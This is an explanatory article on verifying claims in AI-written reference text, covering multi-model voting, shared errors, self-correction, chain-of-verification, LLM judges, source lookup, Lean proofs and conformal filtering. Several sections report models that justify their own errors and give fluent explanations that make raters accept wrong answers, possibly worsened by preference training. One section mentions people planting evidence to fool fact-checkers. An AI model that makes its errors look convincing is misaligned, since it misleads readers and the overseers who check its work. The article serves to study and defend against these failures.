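Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave five open models 335 questions, each with two possible answers. Thirty-five were expert-level questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam. The rest were three sets of 100 on facts, common sense and events after the models' training data ended. For each question, the researchers pooled 25 answers from each model and combined the 125 votes in five ways, including a simple majority and votes weighted by stated confidence.

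No method consistently beat a single answer. Taking the majority of 25 answers from GPT-oss-20B alone raised its accuracy on the factual questions from 74% to 80% but lowered it on the common-sense questions from 63% to 39%. The scoring may have contributed to this surprisingly large drop, because the software counted every tie as "false". On the forecasting questions, all the methods did about as well as a coin toss.

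The Surprisingly Popular algorithm is meant for cases where the majority is wrong. Each respondent votes and also predicts how the others will vote, and the algorithm picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but on average they predict that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the algorithm correctly picks "no". The algorithm depends on a minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect others to get it wrong.

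The models seem to have had no such minority. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the algorithm's answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting each other's votes than at judging which answers were true, and their stated confidence tracked agreement nearly as closely as accuracy.

The researchers also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shared facts cannot explain this, so models trained on entirely different facts might still make some of the same choices.

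Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found much more benefit in comparing models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing one. The first took the most common answer among the 12. The second used a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each panel member solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the software chose the solution whose answer agreed with the most panel members' answers. The last column shows what the score would be if a correct solution were chosen whenever the 12 included one.

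| Test | Problems | Most common answer | Panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

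The gain of 20 percentage points on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is firmer evidence, at about seven points on 674 problems. On GPQA, the gain was five questions and could be due to chance. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions instead, the gain on GPQA was 6.6 points and statistically significant, so the benefit in science seems to depend on which model wrote the solutions.

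A panel can also do well simply because its other members are stronger than the model that wrote the solutions. To separate this from the benefit of using different models, Liu compared panels of two, three or four different models with the same number of answers from a single model, averaged over the four models. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, depending on panel size, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from 0.8 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The clearest evidence that diversity itself helps therefore comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Liu also acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the best member when some members are much stronger than others.

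The two papers differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters | four large models from four families |
| Answers per question | 125 | 12 candidates and a panel of four |
| Questions | 335 in four sets | 3,751 in seven sets |
| Possible wrong answers | one | usually several or many |
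| Baseline | a single answer | the most common of 12 answers |

The number of possible wrong answers probably explains much of the conflict. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, so their errors always reinforce each other in a vote. In competition maths, models can give many different wrong answers, which splits the incorrect votes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report some evidence for this from maths problems where a model's most common answer was wrong. A single answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong responses on MATH, an easier set, and 20% to 63% on AIME, where Liu found the largest gain. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that repeated answers help in maths because an external verifier removes the wrong ones. But Liu's panel had no such verifier, so its success seems better explained by wrong answers being spread out.

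The choice of questions also matters. Voting cannot recover a fact that none of the models learned, which is roughly the situation with events after their training data ends. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing GPT-oss-120B's most confident answer gave an accuracy of only 2.8%, while guessing would give 50%. That set seems to contain mostly questions that lead models to the same wrong answer, so it is a poor guide to how often models share errors on ordinary claims.

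Neither paper tested claims from long articles, but the comparison suggests asking a second model open questions rather than yes-or-no ones. Two mistaken models can give different years when asked "In what year did the Aldmere Bridge open?", but they must agree when asked "Did the Aldmere Bridge open in 1931?" because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

### The shared-error floor

However an operator counts the votes, a vote cannot expose an error that every model makes in the same way. Liu calls the rate of such errors the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from four numbers:

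- M is the number of models.
- a is their average accuracy.
- ρ is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that one model's error says nothing about another's.
- s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that other mistaken models also tend to give.

The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that a hard question is hard for every model:

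floor = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k ÷ k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) ÷ (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) ÷ (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The part of the formula after sᴹ is the chance that all M models are wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they all give the same wrong answer if they are all wrong.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.8, an error correlation of 0.5 and a shared-wrong-answer rate of 0.6, k = 1 and (1 − a)k = 0.2. The first model is wrong with probability 0.2/1 = 20%. If it is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the second is wrong with probability 1.2/2 = 60%. If both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.2/3 = 73%. Multiplying these gives an 8.8% chance that all three are wrong, and multiplying that by 0.6³ gives a floor of 1.9%.

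If the errors were independent, the chance that all three models were wrong would be 0.2³ = 0.8%, and the floor would be 0.17%. An operator who assumed independence would underestimate the floor by a factor of 11. The correlation in this example is realistic, since Liu measured an average of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model.

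The next table extends the example to larger panels. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, because there is only one wrong answer.

| Models | Independent errors, s = 0.6 | Correlation 0.5, s = 0.6 | Correlation 0.5, yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17% | 1.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 5.9% |

Adding a model roughly halves the floor on open questions but lowers it much less on yes-or-no questions. In the worked batch, where 96% of the 10,000 claims are true, three models with an accuracy of 0.96 and the same values of ρ and s would agree on a wrong answer for about 31 claims. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

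In Liu's tests, the software marked all four models wrong for the same answer on six of the 198 GPQA questions (3.0%). Two of those six answers were right, but the software had rejected their format. In the other four cases, the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For example, all four models gave the energy needed to form a compound as 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key gave it per gram.

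Liu describes the floor as near zero in maths. It was 0% on both AIME tests and 0.4% on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, but 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, it was 14.3%.

On MATH-500, the four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. Only 70% of their unanimous answers were right on MMLU-Pro, and 77% on GPQA, where they agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions. Because the accuracy of unanimous answers varies this much between subjects, an operator who publishes only those answers has to measure it on labelled claims of the kind the system writes.

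The formula can't replace that measurement, because its inputs, accuracy and error correlation, also have to come from labelled questions. Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough. The simple version can also be far off: it predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro, where models spread their errors over several popular wrong options, but the measured figure was 14.3%. A version that allows for several shared wrong answers predicted 15.5%, but it still gave only 2.2% for OlympiadBench, about half the measured rate.

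### Later text fits the earlier mistake

A mistake early in an article can also affect the text that follows, because the model continues from everything it has already written. If the Aldmere Bridge opened in 1937 but the model wrote 1931, the bridge's age at its closure and the comparison with the Eastgate Bridge are wrong too. Both agree with the false date, so a check for internal consistency finds no error in the paragraph.

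An error that varies between runs can become fixed within one article. If the operator asks for the opening year in ten fresh conversations, the model might answer 1931 seven times and another year three times. If each prompt includes the article, which gives the year as 1931, all ten answers could easily be 1931 because the model can copy the date. The agreement check would then pass an error that it could have caught without the article in the prompt.

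Simhi and colleagues cite experiments published before 2025 in which a first wrong output led models to write increasingly elaborate false explanations, an effect researchers call snowballing. They take this as a sign that a model may struggle to correct itself once it has committed to an answer, even if it has knowledge that contradicts that answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models without outside feedback often justified their errors instead of detecting them. These results come from older models and don't show how current ones behave. A model that works through a problem before answering has more opportunity to notice a mistake, although it can also build its reasoning on one.

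More recent evidence is indirect. Liu had a model read each of the 12 solutions in full and score it from 0 to 10. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 62.2% accuracy on OlympiadBench, lower than the 65.4% from taking the most common answer. The steps of a wrong solution may follow from one another, so checking its reasoning can be less informative than solving the problem again. The panel members in Liu's test saw none of the 12 solutions, so errors in those solutions could not influence their answers.

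The same precaution applies to a fact in an article. An operator checking the opening date should leave the article out of the prompt. The operator should also ask about the date before any claim that depends on it, because testing the bridge's age first would only confirm that 2019 minus 1931 is 88.

### Explanations can persuade

Readers often judge a claim by the explanation that comes with it, and a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well an explanation helps someone tell whether an answer is right.

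1. A rater sees a question and an answer, without the explanation, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. A rater judges the same answer with the explanation.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct.
4. They calculate the accuracy of the second judgement in each group and average the four results.

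A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the groups have equal weight, a rater can't score well by accepting every answer. If 90% of a model's answers are right, such a rater is 90% accurate but scores only 0.5 on this measure.

The researchers tested seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two in maths and three in factual knowledge, and used three other language models as raters. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because the raters accepted their wrong answers. The table shows this for wrong answers on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

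| Model | Accuracy | Errors first accepted, then caught with the explanation | Errors first caught, and still caught with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 48% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 33% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% |

When shown Grok-4's explanations, the raters accepted about 80% of the wrong answers that they had rejected without them. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of the explanations, because the raters could reason before judging an answer without an explanation but had to judge at once when they saw one. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because its results came closest to the judgements of human participants.

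Llama 4 Maverick was one exception to the pattern on MATH500, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models, 0.83. On the easiest maths test, the most accurate model made only four or five mistakes in 200 questions, too few to show much about how raters treat its errors.

In a smaller human study, nineteen undergraduates judged answers to 40 maths problems. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on about 150 judgements, so the difference could be chance. The study found no sign that explanations helped these students, who could already solve many of the problems. It doesn't show how explanations would affect readers who know less than the model, as most readers of a reference article do.

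Training may contribute to the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested Tülu 3.1 8B on school maths problems after each stage of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, its explanations helped raters catch 72% of the errors they had accepted when they saw only the answer. After further training on which of two answers people preferred, raters caught only 60%, although the model's accuracy had risen from 66% to 82%. With the final version of the model, they caught 66%. The researchers suggest that preference training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removes signs that could have alerted a reader.

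Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style gave mixed results. Making the least confident explanations sound uncertain usually improved the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every explanation worked about as well as hedging selected ones. If the model can't identify which of its answers are wrong, it can't add warnings where they are needed.

The most consistently helpful rewrites added information. In maths, the software compared each solution with alternative solutions and pointed out where they differed, which raised the scores of three small models by 0.02 to 0.08. This method would probably miss a stable error, since the alternatives would contain it too. The same comparison did not reliably help on factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the explanation, and a rewrite marked the claims that the stronger model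 judged false or could not verify. This raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09, but it still misses any error that the stronger model shares.

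## Choosing a check for each kind of claim

In the worked batch, repeating a question to the same model leaves 208 false claims, and 160 of them are stable errors. To find those, an operator needs an independent check, meaning one that the causes of the original error don't make more likely to fail. Few checks are fully independent, but the table lists seven in rough order from least to most independent.

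| Check | Shares with the writer | Can catch | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same conversation | model, prompt and draft | slips, broken explicit conditions | stable errors, errors the draft suggests again | one more call |
| fresh session | model | errors that came from the draft or from chance | stable errors | one call per question |
| different model | part of the training text | errors peculiar to the first model | shared errors | one call to a second model |
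| source lookup | sometimes the source | claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support | errors in the source | a search and a careful reading |
| recomputation or running code | the inputs | wrong arithmetic, failing code | wrong inputs, wrong formula | almost nothing once the code exists |
| formal proof | the formal statement | any invalid step | a statement that doesn't match the text | mostly skilled work on the translation |
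| human expert | sometimes the sources | errors of meaning, context and inference | mistakes common in the field | minutes to hours per claim |

The order depends on how the operator carries out each check. For example, a model that checks its own claim against the source may misread the passage the same way twice.

### Asking the same model to reconsider

The simplest check is to ask the model, in a second message, to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this without giving the models any new information. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

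Some of the earlier studies that reported gains used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% under those conditions. Debate between copies of a model didn't solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Those models are out of date, and newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and gives a formula that explains much of the variation. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils:

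change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

When a model revises its answers, the change in accuracy depends partly on how many were right at first. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because only 17% of its first answers were right. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were right.

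An operator's text usually resembles the second case. Among the examples for which Zhang gives full counts, Olmo 3.1 32B spoiled the smallest share of its right answers, 1.4%, and repaired 20.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a revision of the original worked batch would repair about 83 of the 400 false claims and spoil about 137 of the 9,600 true ones. The rates come from reading questions and would differ for articles, but they show that when most claims are already true, even a low rate of spoiling can add more errors than the revision repairs.

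The same revision is more useful for choosing which claims to send to a better check. The operator can keep the original claims and only flag those that the model changed. Of the 220 flagged claims, 83 (38%) are false, compared with 4% of the whole batch.

Zhang also tried five wordings of the request on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and the neutral wording lowered it the least. Automatic revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

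Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, already do some checking along the way, but it seems to change few results. *First Try Matters* (2025) found in eight models that final accuracy depended mainly on the first candidate answer, and that the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that most rechecks confirm what the model has already written.

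A separate revision after the answer can still help with some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models. On a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values to satisfy every condition on a list, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. This is probably because a model can go down the list and test each condition.

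On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.2 points. It changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. It therefore lost more than a quarter of the answers it had first got right. The claim that a bridge opened in 1931 is more like these questions than the puzzle, because it comes with no list of conditions to test. Stav and colleagues didn't test long texts.

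In tests on problems that combine images and text, *SVSR* (2026) found that rechecking an answer by solving the problem again gave the most accurate verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards confirming the answer. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between these methods, because a check that approves every claim scores well when most claims are true.

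### Chain-of-verification

In chain-of-verification, the model checks its claims in a more structured way and without seeing its draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe several versions in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The most effective one works as follows, with the Aldmere Bridge as the example.

1. The model writes a draft, which says that the bridge opened in May 1931.
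2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its facts, such as "When did the Aldmere Bridge open?"
3. The model answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft.
4. In another prompt, the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict.
5. The model rewrites the text, using the facts that survived the comparison.

An operator who has already split the text into claims can base the step 2 questions on them. The table shows what each part of the method added when Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, wrote biographies. The middle column gives the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, measured with FActScore.

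| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| each answer in its own prompt | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| the same, with a separate comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the columns gives rough counts of facts per biography. The full method cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5, but it also reduced supported facts by about 0.5.

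Checking helps because models answer more accurately when asked about one fact at a time. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right. When asked about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, which models tended to answer with yes whether or not the fact was right.

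A question must ask for the same fact as the claim, or the comparison is invalid. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model answers 1836, and they treat the two dates as inconsistent. But both dates are right because they belong to different events, so the check would have flagged a true claim.

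The larger weakness is that the same model still supplies every answer, so the errors it makes consistently remain. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also argues that chain-of-verification can confirm a wrong answer without outside data. The method suits errors that vary between runs, which account for 48 of the remaining 208 in the worked batch.

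### A second model as reviewer

An operator with enough money for two reviews could run the same model twice or use two different models. Song (2026) compared these options in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and further sessions planted five errors in each. Reviewers listed the faults they saw, and software matched those lists against the 150 planted errors.

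One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 (42.7%).

The result is weaker evidence for using different models than it looks, because GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. On the 29 texts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

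The measurement also has faults. Song didn't check the matching software by hand, and the software could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. It also compared keywords in Korean, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. That comparison used each reviewer's first run. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and the pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs still found more, but the headline figures are at the top of both ranges.

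Planted errors also differ from stable errors, which matter most here. Claude wrote the planted errors on request, so it may have known the correct version of each. A second review by the same model should therefore do worse on stable errors than it did in this experiment.

Starting a fresh session made little difference on its own. Song scored each reviewer with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Claude scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original conversation, not a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7, significantly lower than the fresh session's score. Repeating a review in the same conversation therefore seems a poor use of a model call.

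The choice of reviewer had more effect. When both also saw the original request, GPT-5.4 scored about 32 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0. Claude did best on code, while the other models did better on tutorials.

A different model makes its own mistakes as a reviewer. By Song's keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models were claims that a feature or tool in the text didn't exist. A reviewer with older training data can easily make the same mistake about a recent event, so an operator should treat its objection as a reason to look the claim up.

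### How often judges share errors

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether a second judge corrects the first one's errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*) had 18 models decide whether research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The errors of three of the best judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding.

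In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that different judges often made the same errors. They compared two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, with three low-priced language models. On the 84 rating errors in which the first decision model, Jev, was most confident, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

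Much of the conflict disappears once the two measures are comparable. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors that either judge makes, independent judges with the accuracies Peng and colleagues report would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding. (This treats their balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy.) The measured overlap is low, but about three to four times as high as that. Under this definition, a second judge would repeat 28% of the first judge's errors on reports and 34% on coding.

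Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors, which a second judge is least likely to correct. The ratings in their study were also more open to dispute. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and they disagreed with each other in 62 of those, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable ratings. Neither study asked the judges to recall facts about the world.

A second judge should therefore catch many ordinary misreadings but few of the errors the first judge makes confidently. This limits the savings from a cascade, in which a cheap judge checks every claim and passes the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades with low-priced language models as the second judge cut costs but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The cheap judge didn't pass on its confident errors, and the more expensive judge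 would have repeated most of them.

Few checks cost less than model judges. Based on the costs that Rao and Callison-Burch report, 10,000 verdicts on short texts would cost about 13 cents with Jev and between $4 and $41 with the language models. Longer texts cost more.

A judge also makes fewer errors when it is set up well. Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly accepted partial evidence as full support or demanded things the requirement didn't mention. In the coding records, putting four or five requirements into one call lowered every tested model's score, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority of three to five votes helped, but further votes added little.

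### Looking up the source

A citation can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test.

**Does the source exist?** Software can fetch the document and compare its title, author and date with the citation. This takes little effort and catches invented references, but a real document may have nothing to do with the claim.

**Does the source support the claim?** A person or a model has to compare the cited passage with the claim. If the claim is that the Aldmere Bridge opened in May 1931 and the county record says only that it "opened in 1931", the record doesn't support the month. A judge that accepts partial evidence would still accept the claim. Peng and colleagues tested judges on whether research reports met factual requirements. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a balanced accuracy of 93.8%, which is the average of its accuracy on requirements that the report met and its accuracy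 on those it didn't. Most of the others scored between 86% and 91%.

The county record could contain a typing error, in which case the claim would be false even though the citation is accurate. To check whether the claim is true, the operator needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first, such as a newspaper from the week of the opening.

An answer with a link may have passed none of these tests. A model with web search can read a good page and still cite it for a claim that goes further than the page supports. An operator who wants a citation-accuracy rate should report results for the three tests separately, because a system could score 99% on the first and much lower on the second.

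The third test becomes harder when generated pages enter the search results. Suppose a generated article gives the wrong opening date, a travel site copies the date, and a local history page copies the travel site. A later lookup finds three pages that agree on 1931, but all three repeat the same mistake, which is called circular sourcing. If developers then train a new model on those pages, the error may become stable.

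To avoid this, the operator should count independent sources instead of pages. A document from before the first generated article can't have copied it, so an old newspaper is better evidence than ten recent websites. The operator should also exclude their own published articles from the search and treat pages with the same unusual wording as one source. People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *SoK* cites work in which people manipulated automatic fact-checkers by planting evidence.

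The lookup should leave a record that others can use. *SoK* explains that the professional code for fact-checkers requires them to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. The dependency record already holds the passage and its date, so the operator only has to add why the passage settles the question.

### Recomputing and running code

A short program can check a calculation, such as subtracting 1931 from 2019 to get 88, without a second opinion. It gives the same answer every time and can check thousands of claims with very little computing time. Running a code example shows whether it produces the output that the text gives. A program can also test every condition in the logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues exactly, so there is little reason to ask the model to do it.

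Redoing a calculation can't detect a wrong formula or a wrong input, such as a false opening date. For example, Gemini's false figure for small-boat arrivals came from a correct subtraction.

The operator should therefore take the inputs from the dependency record, check them as sourced facts, and have someone write the formula from the question without seeing the article's calculation. Code tests have a similar limit, since they check the code only on the cases they contain.

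### What a formal proof certifies

For mathematics, an operator can go further and ask for a proof that software can check, written in a programming language such as Lean. People or models write the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code.

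Anyone can run the kernel again, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. *SoK* calls such a separately checkable record a warrant. A warrant is stronger than a judge's approval, and it keeps small risks of error from adding up over a long chain of steps.

The proof itself can still have a gap if the writer used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step, or added an axiom that assumes what they wanted to prove. Lean warns about the placeholder and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so checking for both takes little time.

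A wrong translation is harder to notice because the kernel checks the formal statement, while the reader sees an English sentence. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If the translator writes "p is prime or p + 2 is prime" instead of "p is prime and p + 2 is prime", the formal statement follows easily from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but an article that announced a proof of the twin prime conjecture would be false.

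Translations can fail in less visible ways. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both below 2 and above 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Some standard definitions also differ from everyday use. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a theorem about differences may not mean what a reader expects.

The kernel can't test whether the code matches the sentence. A mathematician, or a second model that hasn't seen the English version, can translate the code back into English for comparison. Checking the code against known cases also helps. The faulty version of the conjecture would count 7 as an example although 9 isn't prime, which reveals the wrong "or".

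Ordinary claims are even harder to put into formal language. "Unemployment fell last year" needs a country, a period, a definition of unemployment and a version of the statistics before software can test it. *SoK* found no formal specification of this step in the 121 works it covers. In a reference article about a bridge, Lean could confirm the arithmetic but not the bridge's opening date.

### Human experts

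A human expert can notice that a claim is technically true but misleading, that a source is unreliable, or that an inference depends on an unstated premise. Experts also make mistakes, especially when they rely on the same textbook as the model or read the model's explanation before forming their own view.

Peng and colleagues trained annotators, had two groups label 2,458 requirements independently, and then settled the disagreements. This took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. At that rate, 10,000 claims would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, even though the researchers had already removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

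On research reports, the best model judge scored 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for the human reference. On coding records, it scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. Because a model can check whether a passage matches a claim about as well as a person can, human time is hard to justify for that task. It is better spent on disputed inferences, claims where an error could hurt someone, and cases where two checks disagree.

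The next table applies this to the kinds of claim in the article about the Aldmere Bridge, with a mathematical theorem added.

| Kind of claim | First check | Further check if an error would be serious |
|---|---|---|
| sourced fact (opening date) | source lookup | a second source of separate origin |
| calculation (age at closure) | recomputation | source lookup for both dates |
| inference (quality of the steel) | a different model, given the premises but not the conclusion | an engineer |
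| forecast (return of lorries) | lookup of the plan behind it | an expert's view of the conditions |
| judgement (most beautiful bridge) | none | an editor decides whether to keep it |
| theorem | a second derivation by a different model | a Lean proof, and a mathematician to read the formal statement |

### The second check on the worked batch

The agreement check leaves 9,328 claims in the batch, 208 of them false. The operator considers two ways to continue. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that neither check flags a true claim.

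A second model answers an open question about each claim. It repeats 100 of the 160 stable errors and misses 10 of the 48 other errors, so 110 of the 208 false claims remain. A source lookup catches 70% of both kinds of error, leaving 62 false claims.

| | Before | After a second model | After a source lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | | 98 | 146 |
| False claims left | 208 | 110 | 62 |
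| Claims left | 9,328 | 9,230 | 9,182 |
| Share false | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Running both checks would leave 33 false claims if the lookup also caught 70% of the 110 that the second model missed. It would probably catch fewer, because a falsehood common enough for two models to repeat is also likely to appear on the pages that a search returns. The operator chooses the lookup alone, so 62 of the 9,182 claims left in the batch are false.

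Assuming no false alarms is generous. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 94% of true claims and 94% of false ones, close to the best score on factual requirements in the test by Peng and colleagues. It would catch 196 of the 208 false claims but also flag 547 true ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove nearly three true claims for every false one, so an operator should confirm each flag with a person or a second source before removing the claim.

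## Bounding the error rate by filtering and random audit

After the source lookup, the worked batch contains 9,182 claims, of which 62 are false, though the operator cannot know this. Conformal filtering and random audits both bound such errors. A conformal filter deletes claims below a confidence threshold, which the operator sets so that a chosen share of articles will contain no false claim. In an audit, people carefully check a random sample of claims to estimate the error rate, without changing the text.

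### The filtering algorithm

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the basic version. It works with any confidence score, even a badly calibrated one. The operator first chooses α, the share of responses that may still contain a false claim. A response is whatever the system writes for one prompt, such as an article.

1. Collect n responses of the kind the system will go on writing. Split them into claims, score each claim, and have people label it true or false.
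2. For each response, find the lowest threshold at which every retained claim is true. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In every new response, delete the claims that score below this threshold.

Suppose a calibration article has three true claims, scored 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, and one false claim, scored 0.82. Its threshold is just above 0.82, which also deletes the true claim scored 0.70. An article with no false claims has a threshold of zero. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the system uses the 90th smallest threshold, because (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If that threshold is 0.85, the system deletes every claim scored below 0.85 from new articles.

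An operator can change the target without relabelling anything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same responses, scores and labels for targets of 90% and 95%, and only the threshold differs. But the number of labelled responses limits how strict the target can be. With 99 responses and a target of 99.5%, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 thresholds, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to delete everything.

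### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration responses and the new response are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of articles meet this condition.

Suppose someone has also found the lowest safe threshold for the new response. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 thresholds. The filter removes all the false claims if this threshold is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100. The probability that the filter removes them all is therefore 90%. In general, this probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two thresholds are equal, and ties can only raise it.

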